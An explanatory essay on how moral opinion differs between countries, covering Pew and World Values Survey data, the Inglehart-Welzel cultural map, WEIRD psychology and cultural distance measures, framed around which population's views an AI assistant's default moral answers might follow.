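# How moral values differ between nations, and what an AI that followed world opinion would do differently

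## What it means for an AI to follow world moral opinion

Moral opinion differs from country to country, and social scientists have measured the differences with large international surveys since the early 1980s. AI assistants have users in nearly all of those countries, and the users bring them moral questions. Users everywhere ask, for example, whether a woman should leave a marriage that has made her unhappy for years, even though her husband is neither violent nor unfaithful. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, conducted in the first half of 2025, 4 percent of adults in Sweden and 55 percent in Nigeria said that getting a divorce is morally unacceptable (*Topline questionnaire*, 2026).

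An assistant could tell the woman that her happiness counts, that she is free to go and that a family lawyer can explain the steps. This is ordinary advice in Stockholm, but in Lagos it relies on a view that more than half of Nigerians reject. The assistant could instead urge her to speak to her parents and her pastor or imam before she breaks up a family, which many Nigerians would probably expect from a sensible aunt and many Swedes would hear as a reproach. "Only you can decide" is also a moral position, because it assumes that the decision belongs to her alone and that the couple's relatives, or God, have no say. If the assistant refuses to advise her, she is left with whatever the people around her already think, so the effect of refusing also differs between the two cities.

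The survey figures do not show what either public would tell this woman. Pew asked about divorce in general, and 13 percent of Nigerians volunteered that it depends on the situation. A Nigerian who condemns divorce may still tell a sister to leave a man who beats her. The figures are also national averages, and opinion in Lagos, Nigeria's largest city, may differ.

### Three candidates for the reference population

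A model's default behavior is what it does when neither the user nor the company that deploys it has given a relevant instruction. A Catholic counseling service in Manila can instruct an assistant to answer according to Church teaching, and a user in Stockholm can ask how a Muslim scholar would see her case. Such instructions replace the default, but they don't settle how the assistant should answer when no one has given any.

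One proposal is that the default should follow the prevailing moral opinion of some group of people, its reference population. "Follow" can mean that the model gives the majority answer as its own, or that it reproduces the whole spread of answers. In Nigeria, the majority answer is that divorce is unacceptable, but 14 percent call it acceptable and 17 percent say it is not a moral issue. A model that reproduced the spread would tell the woman that most people in her country would disapprove and that about three in ten would not.

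An AI could use Western opinion as its reference, and current language models already answer much as Westerners do. If "Western" means the European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland, Iceland, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the West has about 950 million of the world's 8.3 billion people, or roughly one in nine. Psychologists use the term WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic) for the populations that most of their discipline has studied, and it covers much the same countries. Some writers also count Latin America as Western, which raises the share to about one in five. Western countries differ on some moral questions. Nine in ten Americans told Pew that a married person's affair is morally wrong, compared with 53 percent of the French, and Americans are nearly six times as likely as Swedes to condemn divorce.

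Another candidate is population-weighted world opinion, which weights each country's result by its population so that each person counts equally. Suppose the world consisted only of Sweden, with about 10.6 million people, and Nigeria, with about 235 million. If 4 percent of Swedes and 55 percent of Nigerians condemn divorce, the plain average is just under 30 percent, a minority, but the weighted average is 53 percent, a majority. In the real world, India alone has about 1.5 times as many people as the whole West, as defined above, and 65 percent of Indian adults call divorce unacceptable. A model that followed population-weighted opinion would give every user the same answer, including users in countries where most people reject it.

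The remaining candidate is the opinion of the user's own country, which would give the woman in Stockholm and the woman in Lagos different answers. Neither answer would depend on a foreign majority's views, but nationality is only a rough guide to a person's morals. Among Nigerians, 63 percent of Muslims and 51 percent of Christians find divorce unacceptable. For a Nigerian nurse who lives in Stockholm, either country could count as her own, and an assistant often cannot tell where its user is from. Following national opinion also means answering dissenters according to the majority's views, and a woman who wants to leave her husband in a country where most people disapprove of divorce may well be a dissenter.

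The phrase "global majority" has two senses, which can blur these distinctions. In education and anti-racism work, it means people of African, Asian, indigenous, Latin American or mixed heritage, who by the usual count make up about three quarters of humanity. Rosemary Campbell-Stephens used it this way as early as 2003 in her work on training school leaders, and its supporters prefer it to labels such as "ethnic minority". The sense that matters for a model's answers is more than half of the world's adults on a given question, whoever they are. People in the first group have no single view of divorce, which 65 percent call unacceptable in India, 21 percent in Brazil and 7 percent in Japan. They can also share a view with people outside the group, as most Indians and most Nigerians do with most Americans on extramarital affairs.

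Which of an AI model's default answers to moral questions would change if the model followed population-weighted world opinion? Would those changes correct an imposition of Western values on everyone else, or undo moral progress?

### What a survey of moral opinion measures

A survey is nationally representative when its respondents resemble the country's adults closely enough that their answers can be used to estimate how all adults would answer. Researchers usually start from a probability sample, in which every adult has a known chance of selection. They then weight the answers, so if young men make up 15 percent of adults but only 10 percent of respondents, each young man's answer counts one and a half times.

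For a share *p* among *n* people drawn at random, the 95 percent margin of error from chance alone is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Pew's Nigerian figure of 55 percent comes from 1,037 interviews, which gives a margin of about 3 percentage points either way. The formula does not include the country's population, so a thousand interviews can describe more than 200 million people. The result is a lower bound, however, because weighting the responses reduces precision somewhat. For the 3,605 Americans in the survey, the formula gives 1.6 points, while *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026), Pew's report on the same data, gives 1.9.

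Other errors do not shrink as the sample grows. Counting refusals and dropouts at earlier stages, only 3 percent of the Americans Pew tried to recruit answered the survey, so the American figures depend heavily on weighting. Pew interviewed Swedes by phone and Nigerians and Indians in person, while nearly all the Americans answered online. People tend to give more socially acceptable answers to an interviewer in their home than on an online form. This may inflate disapproval by a few points in the countries with home visits, but it could hardly account for the 51-point gap between Nigeria and Sweden.

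Pew asked people whether each of nine behaviors was morally acceptable, morally unacceptable, or not a moral issue. The World Values Survey, which is older and larger, uses a different kind of question. Researchers have run it in waves since 1981 in over 120 countries with almost 90 percent of the world's people, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page. Political scientists draw their best-known chart of national values, the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, from its data. No single wave reaches all those countries. The seventh, from 2017 to 2022, consisted of 64 national surveys, and in Nigeria interviewers questioned 1,237 people at home in Hausa, Igbo or Yoruba, according to the International Household Survey Network's *World Values Survey* (2024).

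Respondents to that survey rate 19 acts, including the death penalty and claiming government benefits without being entitled to them, on a scale from 1, "never justifiable", to 10, "always justifiable". Researchers call these questions justifiability items. Only the two ends of the scale are labelled, so analysts have to decide what a 4 or a 7 means. King's College London's *A growing liberalisation* (2023), which compares 24 countries, counts 8 to 10 as "justifiable", 4 to 7 as "maybe justifiable" and 1 to 3 as "not justifiable". By that rule, 79 percent of Swedes and 5 percent of Nigerians find divorce justifiable.

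Whether a majority exists can depend on where the analyst divides the scale. In the Philippines in 2019, 31 percent of 1,200 respondents chose 1 for divorce, 8 percent chose 10, and the largest group in between, 16 percent, chose 5, according to the Philippine entry in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024). Under the King's College London rule, 47 percent reject divorce, 34 percent are in the middle and 19 percent accept it, so no group has a majority. If the scale is instead split in half, with 1 to 5 counted as rejection and 6 to 10 as acceptance, 70 percent reject it. The contrast between Sweden and Nigeria does not depend on such choices. In the previous wave, the average answer on divorce was 8.4 in Sweden, according to IHSN's *World Values Survey 2011, Wave 6* (2021), and 2.7 in Nigeria, according to IHSN's *World Values Survey 2012, Wave 6* (2021).

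For countries between those extremes, the two kinds of question can produce very different results. The table shows, in percent, Pew's 2025 figures on divorce beside the share of people King's College London counted as finding it justifiable.

| Country | Acceptable (Pew) | Not a moral issue (Pew) | Unacceptable (Pew) | Justifiable, 8–10 (World Values Survey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 70 | 25 | 4 | 79 |
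| United States | 31 | 45 | 23 | 38 |
| Brazil | 57 | 19 | 21 | 41 |
| South Korea | 41 | 45 | 12 | 11 |
| Indonesia | 27 | 20 | 45 | 7 |
| Nigeria | 14 | 17 | 55 | 5 |
| India | 12 | 13 | 65 | not in the comparison |

South Korea's results differ strikingly between the two surveys. On the World Values Survey item, it ranks near Iran and Indonesia, among the publics least willing to call divorce justifiable. In Pew's data it ranks next to Canada, and only one South Korean in eight objects to divorce. Part of the gap may be a real change in opinion, since the interviews were about seven years apart, but much of it probably comes from differences between the questions. A South Korean who chose 6 on the World Values Survey's ten-point scale fell into the "maybe" group, and the same person could easily have told Pew that divorce is acceptable or not a moral issue. A model that followed South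 Korean opinion would therefore treat divorce as suspect or as unremarkable depending on which survey its developers used.

A reference population also needs a date, because opinions change. In 2013, 59 percent of Kenyans said that divorce was morally unacceptable, but by 2025 the share had fallen to 30 percent. In India, the share rose from 53 to 65 percent over about the same period, and Evans and colleagues attribute most of the rise to women. The disapproval faced by the woman with the unhappy marriage may therefore not come mainly from men.

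### Wrong, illegal, and what an AI should say

All these figures measure personal disapproval, not support for banning something by law. Most people think it is wrong to break a promise to a friend, but hardly anyone wants it to be illegal. Law can also be stricter than opinion. When the Philippine interviews took place, the country's law allowed almost nobody except Muslims to divorce, yet more than half of the respondents rated divorce 4 or higher on the scale.

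In 2025, 59 percent of Indian adults told Pew that homosexuality is morally unacceptable, yet a majority of Indians supported same-sex marriage in an earlier Pew survey, according to the American LGBTQ magazine The Advocate. The surveys had different respondents and took place in different years, so they don't show how many Indians hold both views, and opinion may have shifted in between. But the two views are compatible, because a person can disapprove of a relationship and still think the state should register it. In Nigeria, 96 percent call homosexuality unacceptable, and only 2 percent favored same-sex marriage in the earlier survey. An observer who knew only how many people in a country disapprove of homosexuality could not tell which of these two patterns it follows.

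Neither Pew's moral questions nor the justifiability items cover what an AI should say. A Nigerian who thinks divorce is wrong may want an assistant to tell her unhappy sister so. She may equally feel that moral correction belongs to family and clergy, and that a program from an American company should only explain the court procedure. A Swede who sees nothing wrong with divorce may still not want a machine to encourage one. Using survey results to set an AI's default answers assumes that people want an assistant to voice their own moral judgments. This is plausible for some users, such as parents who want the assistant on a child's phone to back up what they teach at home, but as a general rule it is a guess, because these surveys did not collect opinions on it.

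In the United States and South Korea, 45 percent of adults choose Pew's third answer on divorce, that it is not a moral issue, making it the most common answer, ahead of "acceptable" and "unacceptable." An assistant that followed them would talk to the woman about money, housing and the children. It would not reassure her that leaving is morally fine, because that would treat her question as a moral one.

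## How the World Values Survey cultural map is made

The World Values Survey asks each respondent about 250 questions. The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who founded the association behind the survey, and his German colleague Christian Welzel reduced each country's answers to two numbers and used them as coordinates on a chart. This chart is called the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, and researchers now plot language models on it too.

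The map's vertical axis runs from traditional values at the bottom to secular-rational values at the top. Religion, obedience to authority and national pride matter a great deal in countries near the bottom and less in countries near the top. The horizontal axis runs from survival values on the left to self-expression values on the right. Survival values give priority to economic and physical security and go with distrust of other people. Self-expression values include tolerance, political participation and the freedom to plan one's own life.

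The data come from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, which asks many of the same questions in Europe. Researchers merge the two datasets into the Integrated Values Survey (IVS). For the latest completed round, 2017 to 2022, GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* lists 59,438 European Values Study interviews from 36 countries and 97,220 World Values Survey interviews from 66. Some countries took part in both, so the total is 92 countries and territories.

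### From ten questions to two coordinates

Only ten items determine a country's position, and eight of them are single questions. The other two are indices, whose formulas appear in the University of Denver's *World Value Survey Data*. For the autonomy index, respondents choose up to five qualities that children should learn at home. Independence and determination each add a point, while religious faith and obedience each subtract one. For the post-materialism index, respondents pick the two most important of four national goals. The materialist goals are order and stable prices, and the post-materialist goals are free speech and more say in government. Two materialist choices score 1, one of each scores 2, and two post-materialist choices score 3.

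The table shows the arithmetic for an invented country, using invented round numbers for the averages and standard deviations across countries. A standard score is the country's mean minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. The sign is reversed where necessary so that a positive score always points toward the secular-rational or self-expression end.

| Item | Axis | Country | Average | Standard deviation | Standard score |
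|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of God (1 not at all, 10 very) | Vertical | 8.5 | 7.0 | 2.0 | −0.75 |
| Autonomy index (−2 to 2) | Vertical | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 | −0.60 |
| Abortion (1 never justifiable, 10 always) | Vertical | 2.8 | 3.6 | 1.6 | −0.50 |
| National pride (1 very proud, 4 not at all) | Vertical | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.25 | −0.80 |
| More respect for authority (1 good, 2 don't mind, 3 bad) | Vertical | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.25 | −0.80 |
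| Happiness (1 very happy, 4 not at all) | Horizontal | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.2 | +1.00 |
| Most people can be trusted (percent who agree) | Horizontal | 15 | 27 | 16 | −0.75 |
| Signing a petition (1 have done, 2 might, 3 never would) | Horizontal | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.25 | −0.80 |
| Homosexuality (1 never justifiable, 10 always) | Horizontal | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.0 | −0.40 |
| Post-materialism index (1 to 3) | Horizontal | 1.74 | 1.80 | 0.20 | −0.30 |

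The simplest way to combine the scores is to average the five on each axis. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026), a study of how countries move over time, uses this method. Averaging gives the invented country −0.69 on the vertical axis and −0.25 on the horizontal one.

The standard map uses principal component analysis (PCA) instead of plain averages. PCA looks for the weighted sum of the ten standardized answers that varies most between respondents, then for a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation. A further step, varimax rotation, turns the two axes until each item counts mainly toward one of them. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, followed this procedure and then rescaled the two component scores, PC1 and PC2, with the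 association's formulas:

x = 1.81 · PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 · PC2 − 0.01

If the two averages are used as PC1 and PC2, the invented country is at x = −0.07 and y = −1.12, near the middle from left to right and well down in the traditional half. The rescaling stretches and shifts the axes but doesn't change the order of countries along them.

The same exercise shows how much information the map discards. The invented country is much happier than average and much less trusting, and these largely cancel out on the horizontal axis. The country would move 0.36 to the right if its mean answer on homosexuality rose by two points, or if the share who trust other people rose by 16 percentage points. Someone who sees only the dot cannot tell which change occurred. Only two of the ten items, those on abortion and homosexuality, are about whether an act is justifiable.

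Tao and colleagues ran the PCA on individual respondents and then averaged the scores within each country. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, used the same rescaling formulas but averaged the answers by country first and ran the PCA on those averages. Averaging individual scores pulls the countries closer together, so coordinates from the two procedures are not interchangeable.

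How well the map seems to summarize values also depends on whether one compares individuals or countries. In Tao and colleagues' data, the two components account for 39 percent of the variation among individuals. Among country averages, they account for more than 70 percent, according to a description of the map hosted by KTH, the technical university in Stockholm. Individual quirks mostly cancel out in a national average, so the averages form a more orderly pattern than individual opinions do.

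Even for countries, the map predicts some moral opinions far better than others. The University of Denver's page lists correlations for 65 societies in the 1990s. The view that men make better political leaders than women correlates at 0.88 with the survival end of the horizontal axis, while the view that divorce is never justifiable correlates at only 0.54 with the traditional end of the vertical axis. Squaring these figures shows that the horizontal axis accounts for 77 percent of the variation between countries on political leadership, and the vertical axis for 29 percent of the variation on divorce. A developer who wanted to know what people in a country think of divorce would have to look up their answers to the divorce question.

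### Where countries stand

The map released in February 2023 covers 111 societies. Leuphana University Lüneburg's *New World Values Survey* (2023) places Egypt, Morocco and Qatar toward the lower left, and Sweden, Denmark and Norway toward the upper right. The Institute for Futures Studies, the survey's Swedish partner, points out that the published maps are approximate because they are drawn by hand. The table therefore describes positions in words.

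| Country | Cultural zone | Traditional to secular-rational | Survival to self-expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Protestant Europe | Far toward secular-rational | Far toward self-expression |
| United States | English-speaking | Near the middle | Toward self-expression |
| Japan | Confucian | Far toward secular-rational | Somewhat toward self-expression |
| China | Confucian | Toward secular-rational | Near the middle |
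| Russia | Orthodox Europe | Somewhat toward secular-rational | Toward survival |
| Brazil | Latin America | Toward traditional | Near the middle |
| India | West and South Asia | Toward traditional | Near the middle, on the survival side |
| Nigeria | African-Islamic | Far toward traditional | Toward survival |

The remaining zone is Catholic Europe. Researchers assign countries to these zones by religion, language and history, not by PCA. A country can lie closer on the map to members of another zone than to most members of its own.

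Some dots are based on older data than the map's date suggests, because the makers use earlier waves where they lack recent interviews. India is the most important case. According to the European Values Study's *New dataset versions*, India's 2023 survey entered the data only in April 2024, more than a year after the map came out.

Missing answers can also exclude whole countries. Tao and colleagues had to leave out Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan because at least one of the ten questions had no valid answers there. Daryani and colleagues found that gaps cluster on politically and morally sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. Keeping only countries with complete data therefore tends to remove societies that are far from the West on those questions.

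Each country gets one dot on the map, whatever its population. China and India have more than a third of the world's people but only 2 of the 111 dots. Andorra, with fewer than 100,000 inhabitants, also has a dot in Tao and colleagues' version. The weights in the survey files don't correct for this because they apply only within each national sample. Europe is also overrepresented. The 36 countries in the latest European Values Study make up 39 percent of the joint dataset's countries and territories but have less than a tenth of the world's people. The center of the map is therefore the average of the countries surveyed, and finding the average person's position would require weighting countries by population.

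### Why values move

Inglehart and Welzel explain a country's position mainly by material security. People who grow up close to hunger, disease or war depend on relatives, neighbors and fellow believers for protection, so they have good reason not to offend them. *Cultural Map of the World* (Nugent, 2009) summarizes Welzel's view that wealth reduces this dependence by giving young people money, skills and social contacts of their own, so they feel safe enough to leave communities they did not choose. Inglehart added that people form their basic values early and mostly keep them. An economic boom therefore changes a society's values slowly, as generations raised in security replace those raised without it.

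*Is culture related to strong science* (2019) describes the theory's two phases, one for each axis. Industrialization moves a society up the map, from traditional to secular-rational values, and the later shift to a service economy moves it right, toward self-expression. Factory work replaces religious explanations of the world with technical ones, but it still requires discipline. Office and knowledge work requires people to use their own judgment, and Inglehart and Welzel argue that they then expect to use it in private life and politics too.

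Several Soviet successor states moved back toward survival and traditional values after the economic collapse of the early 1990s, which gives some support to the idea that insecurity promotes those values. Qatar is harder to explain, because it is among the richest countries in the world but lies in the same corner of the map as Egypt. Defenders of the theory can answer that oil made Qatar rich without the factories and offices that are supposed to change people's outlook. The United States is also more traditional than its wealth would predict. Inglehart and Welzel allow for such cases by treating religion and history as lasting influences. *Reciprocity or community* (2021) likewise attributes the clusters on the map to shared religion and historical ties. Including these influences makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute, because its defenders can use history to explain almost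 any country that doesn't move as predicted.

The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes humanity as "in the middle of an emancipatory moral progression". Individual countries have moved less uniformly. Daryani and colleagues traced 40 countries through at least three surveys between about 1999 and 2023 and compared the distance between each country's first and last positions with the length of its path. Ten moved in a steady direction, though not necessarily up and to the right on the map. Four barely moved, and seven seem to have turned back. For the other 19, the samples were too small to determine the shape of the path. Countries have also drifted apart over the past four decades, according to research by Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev that Daryani and colleagues cite. This is compatible with the theory if rich countries have simply moved faster.

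If Inglehart and Welzel are right, rising prosperity will gradually move world opinion toward the part of the map where current language models already are. An AI that held to today's world opinion would then no longer match most people's values.

The eighth wave of the survey, planned for 2024 to 2026, should show whether the movement has continued. It began in January 2024 with Canada and Thailand and aims to cover more than 80 countries, according to a notice by the World Values Survey (2025). National research teams see the data before the public does. In April 2026 the World Values Survey's data pages still ended with wave 7, and its news list a month later showed no wave 8 release. Much of the interviewing was still to come. The European Values Study's *Survey 2026* dates the start of its first national fieldwork to December 2025, with other countries following during 2026.

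### Whether the questions mean the same everywhere

Comparing national averages assumes measurement invariance, meaning that a question measures the same thing in every country. The question about signing petitions shows how this assumption can fail. A Swede who would never sign a petition probably takes little interest in politics, but someone who gives the same answer in a country where the police collect signatories' names may care a great deal about politics and be afraid to sign. That fear would move the country further to the left on the map, even if its people held the same values as Swedes.

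Statisticians usually check for invariance with multigroup confirmatory factor analysis. They assume that an unobserved attitude produces the answers to several questions:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

An item's loading is how strongly answers to it respond to the attitude, and its intercept is the expected answer at a fixed level of that attitude. Analysts estimate both for each country, then test how much worse the model fits when they force the values to be equal across countries. Equal loadings let them compare relationships between variables, but comparing national averages, as the map does, also requires equal intercepts. In the petition example, fear of the police changes the intercept.

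José Alemán and Dwayne Woods applied such tests in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey* (2016) and concluded that Inglehart and Welzel's value dimensions are not comparable across the full range of countries and are coherent in the way intended only in a small number of rich democracies. In *The Index of Emancipative Values* (2018), Boris Sokolov reached a similar conclusion about a later index by Welzel, which combines support for personal autonomy, gender equality, free choice in sexual matters and a voice in politics. That index overlaps with the map's horizontal axis but is not identical to it, so Sokolov's result is only indirect evidence about the map.

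Welzel and Inglehart replied to Alemán and Woods in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016) that the tests apply the wrong standard. A cost-of-living index combines the prices of rent and bread, and is useful even if the two move independently. In their view a values index can work the same way, and should be judged by whether national scores predict what the theory says they should. The map does well by this standard. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) puts the correlation between self-expression values and indices of democracy at about 0.83 to 0.90.

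With Lennart Brunkert and Stefan Kruse, they added a statistical argument in *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes* (2021). Items on a scale with fixed ends cannot correlate strongly when nearly everyone in a country gives the same answer to one of them. Suppose 5 percent of people in one country accept divorce and 50 percent accept contraception. Even if everyone who accepts divorce also accepts contraception, the correlation cannot exceed 0.23. In a second country, where half the population accepts each, it can reach 1. The test would show different loadings in the two countries even if respondents in both understood the questions the same way.

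Bart Meuleman and colleagues answered in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022) by pointing out that existing factor models for ordered categories deal with the problem of fixed ends. They also considered correlations with outside variables a weak test of validity. Petition signing supports this view. Petitions are easier and safer to sign in democracies, so an index that includes them will correlate with democracy even if people everywhere are equally eager to take part in politics.

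The critics are more convincing about small differences, since a gap of a few tenths between two countries could easily come from how people understand one question or what they dare to answer. Misreading alone is much less likely to explain the gap between Sweden and Egypt, which differ in the same direction on many questions. The map is therefore more reliable for showing which countries are far apart than for ranking countries that are close together.

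### Differences within countries

A dot also doesn't show how much people within a country disagree. In Pew's figures for the seven countries compared earlier (Sweden, the United States, Brazil, South Korea, Indonesia, Nigeria and India), an average of 32 percent of people call divorce morally unacceptable, counting each country equally. If a share *p* of people give that answer, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.218 for the seven countries pooled. The variance between the national shares is only 0.045, or 21 percent of the total. The other 79 percent is within countries, even though the comparison includes countries with views as different as Sweden's and India's.

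Vas Taras, Piers Steel and Bradley Kirkman used a different method and got nearly the same proportion. In *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (2016), they pooled several hundred studies of work-related cultural values, such as individualism and deference to superiors, and estimated that about 80 percent of the variation lies within countries. The within-country share depends on the question and on which countries are compared. It would be lower for homosexuality, on which people in some countries are close to unanimous.

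An Indian and a Swede picked at random have a 64 percent chance of disagreeing on whether divorce is morally unacceptable, compared with 50 percent for two Nigerians picked at random.

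## WEIRD psychology and the measurement of cultural distance

The surveys behind the cultural map reach most parts of the world, but experimental psychologists have mostly studied Western students. *The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) introduced the label WEIRD for these subjects and cited an analysis of articles in leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007. Americans made up 68 percent of the subjects in those articles, and 96 percent came from Western industrialized countries, which have about 12 percent of the world's people. In the main social psychology journal, two thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of psychology undergraduates. A randomly chosen American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in a study as a randomly chosen person outside the West.

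Henrich and colleagues argued that narrow samples can mislead, on the grounds that populations differ on many tasks and that Westerners, especially Americans, are often at one end of the range. Neuroanthropology's *We agree it’s WEIRD, but is it WEIRD enough?* (2010), an early response from an anthropologist, called the second claim more controversial.

Their review covered vision, fairness, reasoning and other traits that most researchers had assumed to be the same in all humans. It deliberately left out personal values because psychologists already expected those to vary. The review therefore can't show whether Western opinions on divorce or God are unusual, a question that requires survey data.

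### Experiments outside the West

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line with arrowheads at its ends looks shorter than an equally long line whose end strokes extend outward. In the 1960s, researchers lengthened the shorter-looking line until people in 16 societies judged the two equal. American undergraduates needed it to be about a fifth longer, the most of any group, while San foragers in the Kalahari needed essentially no lengthening. The researchers suspected that growing up among square-cornered rooms makes people more susceptible to the illusion.

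Economic games measure something closer to morality. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of real money with an anonymous partner. Both keep their shares if the partner accepts and get nothing if the partner refuses. Players in industrialized countries usually offer 40 to 50 percent, and partners often refuse offers below about 30 percent. In the dictator game, the partner cannot refuse, so any offer above zero is a gift.

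Anthropologists and economists ran both games in 15 societies, most of them small communities of foragers, herders and farmers. American adults gave the most in the dictator game, nearly twice as much as either the Hadza foragers of Tanzania or the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon. In the ultimatum game, only the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea offered more than the Americans. Societies differed even more in their willingness to punish low offers. The offer that would have earned a proposer the most money was five times as high among Americans as in 70 percent of the other societies.

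Offers were higher where people traded more in markets and where more of them belonged to a world religion, and larger communities punished low offers more. Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, link this pattern to the theory that large societies need norms to keep brief dealings between strangers fair. On that view, American players are generous because they have learned a rule about money and strangers, not because they are kinder in general.

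Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, objected that players may have interpreted the games differently. In almost half of the small-scale societies, for example, people became more willing to refuse as offers rose above an even split. Refusing a large gift is prudent where accepting it creates a debt, and an American who understood the game that way might refuse too. The objection weakens the inference from the games to deep differences in motive, but it does less to justify predicting how Tsimane will behave from how American students behave.

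A later experiment examined moral judgment itself. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) told 322 people in ten societies short stories about someone who strikes another person, poisons a village well, takes another person's bag or breaks a food taboo. In some versions the person acted deliberately or had a motive, and in others the person acted by accident, such as by mistaking the bag for their own, or had a reason not to do it. Listeners rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the person's reputation.

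In the ten societies combined, the odds of a judgment one step harsher were five times as high when intent or motive was present. The factor was 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning, but only 1.5 for the food taboo, which could be due to chance. The effect was largest in the study's two Western communities, Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine. The overall effect was not significant among the Himba, who herd livestock in Namibia, or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. Researchers have reported that people in that part of the Pacific consider it improper to speculate about other people's reasons.

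In all ten societies, people judged a blow much less harshly if the person struck in self-defense or to reach a bucket and put out a fire. Insanity was a strong excuse in Los Angeles but not on Yasawa. No society excused a man who hit a weak person because he believed, unlike the rest of his community, that toughening people up is praiseworthy. Barrett and colleagues concluded that people's reasons for acting affect how they are judged in all ten societies, but how much varies widely. Only about 16 people per society heard the high-intent version of each wrong, so the results for a single act in a single community are uncertain.

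People can also understand intent and still ignore it in a judgment. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe how people in Madagascar respond to incest. They expect disaster even if the couple did not know they were related, and the whole community has to repair the damage. Yet they distinguish deliberate from accidental acts when they discuss other wrongs, and even when they discuss who is to blame for incest. A Himba listener who gave the thief and the absent-minded man the same rating may likewise have been thinking about the missing bag and who should compensate for the loss.

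None of the survey questions discussed so far covers how much intent should matter when people judge an act. If an assistant tells a user that her neighbor did nothing wrong because he took her bag by mistake, it is applying a rule about intent. A developer could not look up how much weight most of the world's adults would give that rule.

### The medieval Church and the family

Henrich and colleagues took no position on why Westerners differ. Nine years later, Henrich and three economists, including Schulz and Bahrami-Rad, proposed an answer in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*. They argue that the Western Church, which became the Roman Catholic Church, broke up Europe's extended kin groups during the Middle Ages.

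The Church forbade people to marry in-laws, godparents, and relatives as distant as sixth cousins, according to a press account quoted by New Savanna (2019). People therefore had to marry outside their kin group, and clans that had held together by marrying among themselves gradually dissolved into small households that relied more on non-relatives. According to the theory, this way of life rewards trust in strangers and independent judgment, and makes conformity and loyalty to one's own group less useful.

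To test this, Schulz and his co-authors measured how long populations had lived under the medieval Western Church and built a Kinship Intensity Index from customs such as cousin marriage. They compared both with psychological measures across countries, across regions of Europe and among individuals from different backgrounds. One measure was the parking record of United Nations diplomats in New York, whose immunity let them ignore tickets without penalty. *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (McDermott-Murphy, 2019) reports that diplomats from countries with more cousin marriage were more likely to get a ticket and less likely to pay it.

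The economist Benjamin Enke found in *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems* (2019) that societies with tight kin ties tend to have moral codes centered on loyalty to the group, while societies with loose ties tend to have rules that apply to everyone, including strangers. Giving a cousin a job, for example, might seem obligatory in a society with tight kin ties and corrupt in one with loose ties.

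These findings are correlations. The countries with long exposure to the Western Church also have similar wealth and schooling, trade with one another and share borders, so they don't count as dozens of independent tests. Comparing regions within Europe removes only some of these differences. Trust in strangers goes with national wealth, and McDermott-Murphy notes that nobody yet knows which causes which. Sweden also fits the theory poorly. It became Christian centuries after Italy and so had less time under the medieval Church, yet it lies farther toward self-expression on the cultural map. Defenders could point to later causes, such as the Reformation or Sweden's wealth, but then the Church explains only part of the pattern.

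Inglehart and Welzel's theory implies that prosperity will bring world opinion closer to Western opinion. If family structure matters more than wealth, a country could grow rich and keep its moral views as long as people still rely on their relatives. Neither theory implies that either set of views is better. Jonathan Beauchamp, one of the economists behind the Church study, stressed that tight families have advantages, including a financial safety net.

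### From a label to a distance

Non-Western societies differ from one another, which is easy to miss when the label WEIRD is used to compare the West with everyone else. In the economic games, the Tsimane and the Sursurunga were at opposite ends of the range, and neither is Western. The five adjectives also do not always apply together. Japan is educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, but most people would not call it Western.

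Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, replaced the two categories with a number for how far apart any two populations are. They borrowed it from population genetics, where the fixation index, *F*<sub>ST</sub>, measures how much two populations differ in their gene variants. In the cultural version, survey questions take the place of positions in the genome, and answers take the place of variants:

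*F*<sub>ST</sub> = (*H*<sub>T</sub> − *H*<sub>g</sub>) / *H*<sub>T</sub>

*H*<sub>T</sub> is the chance that two people drawn at random from both populations combined give different answers to a question. *H*<sub>g</sub> is the average chance that two people from the same population give different answers. Suppose one third of people in country A and two thirds in country B answer yes, and both countries count equally.

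- Within either country, two people disagree with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.444, so *H*<sub>g</sub> = 0.444.
- In the combined population, half say yes, so *H*<sub>T</sub> = 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.5.
- The distance is (0.5 − 0.444) / 0.5 = 0.11.

The distance is 0 if both countries have the same share of yes answers, and 1 if everyone in A says no and everyone in B says yes. Pew's figures on divorce, 4 percent for Sweden and 55 percent for Nigeria, give 0.31. The same gap produces a larger distance when opinion is close to unanimous. Shares of 0 and 20 percent give 0.11, but shares of 40 and 60 percent give only 0.04.

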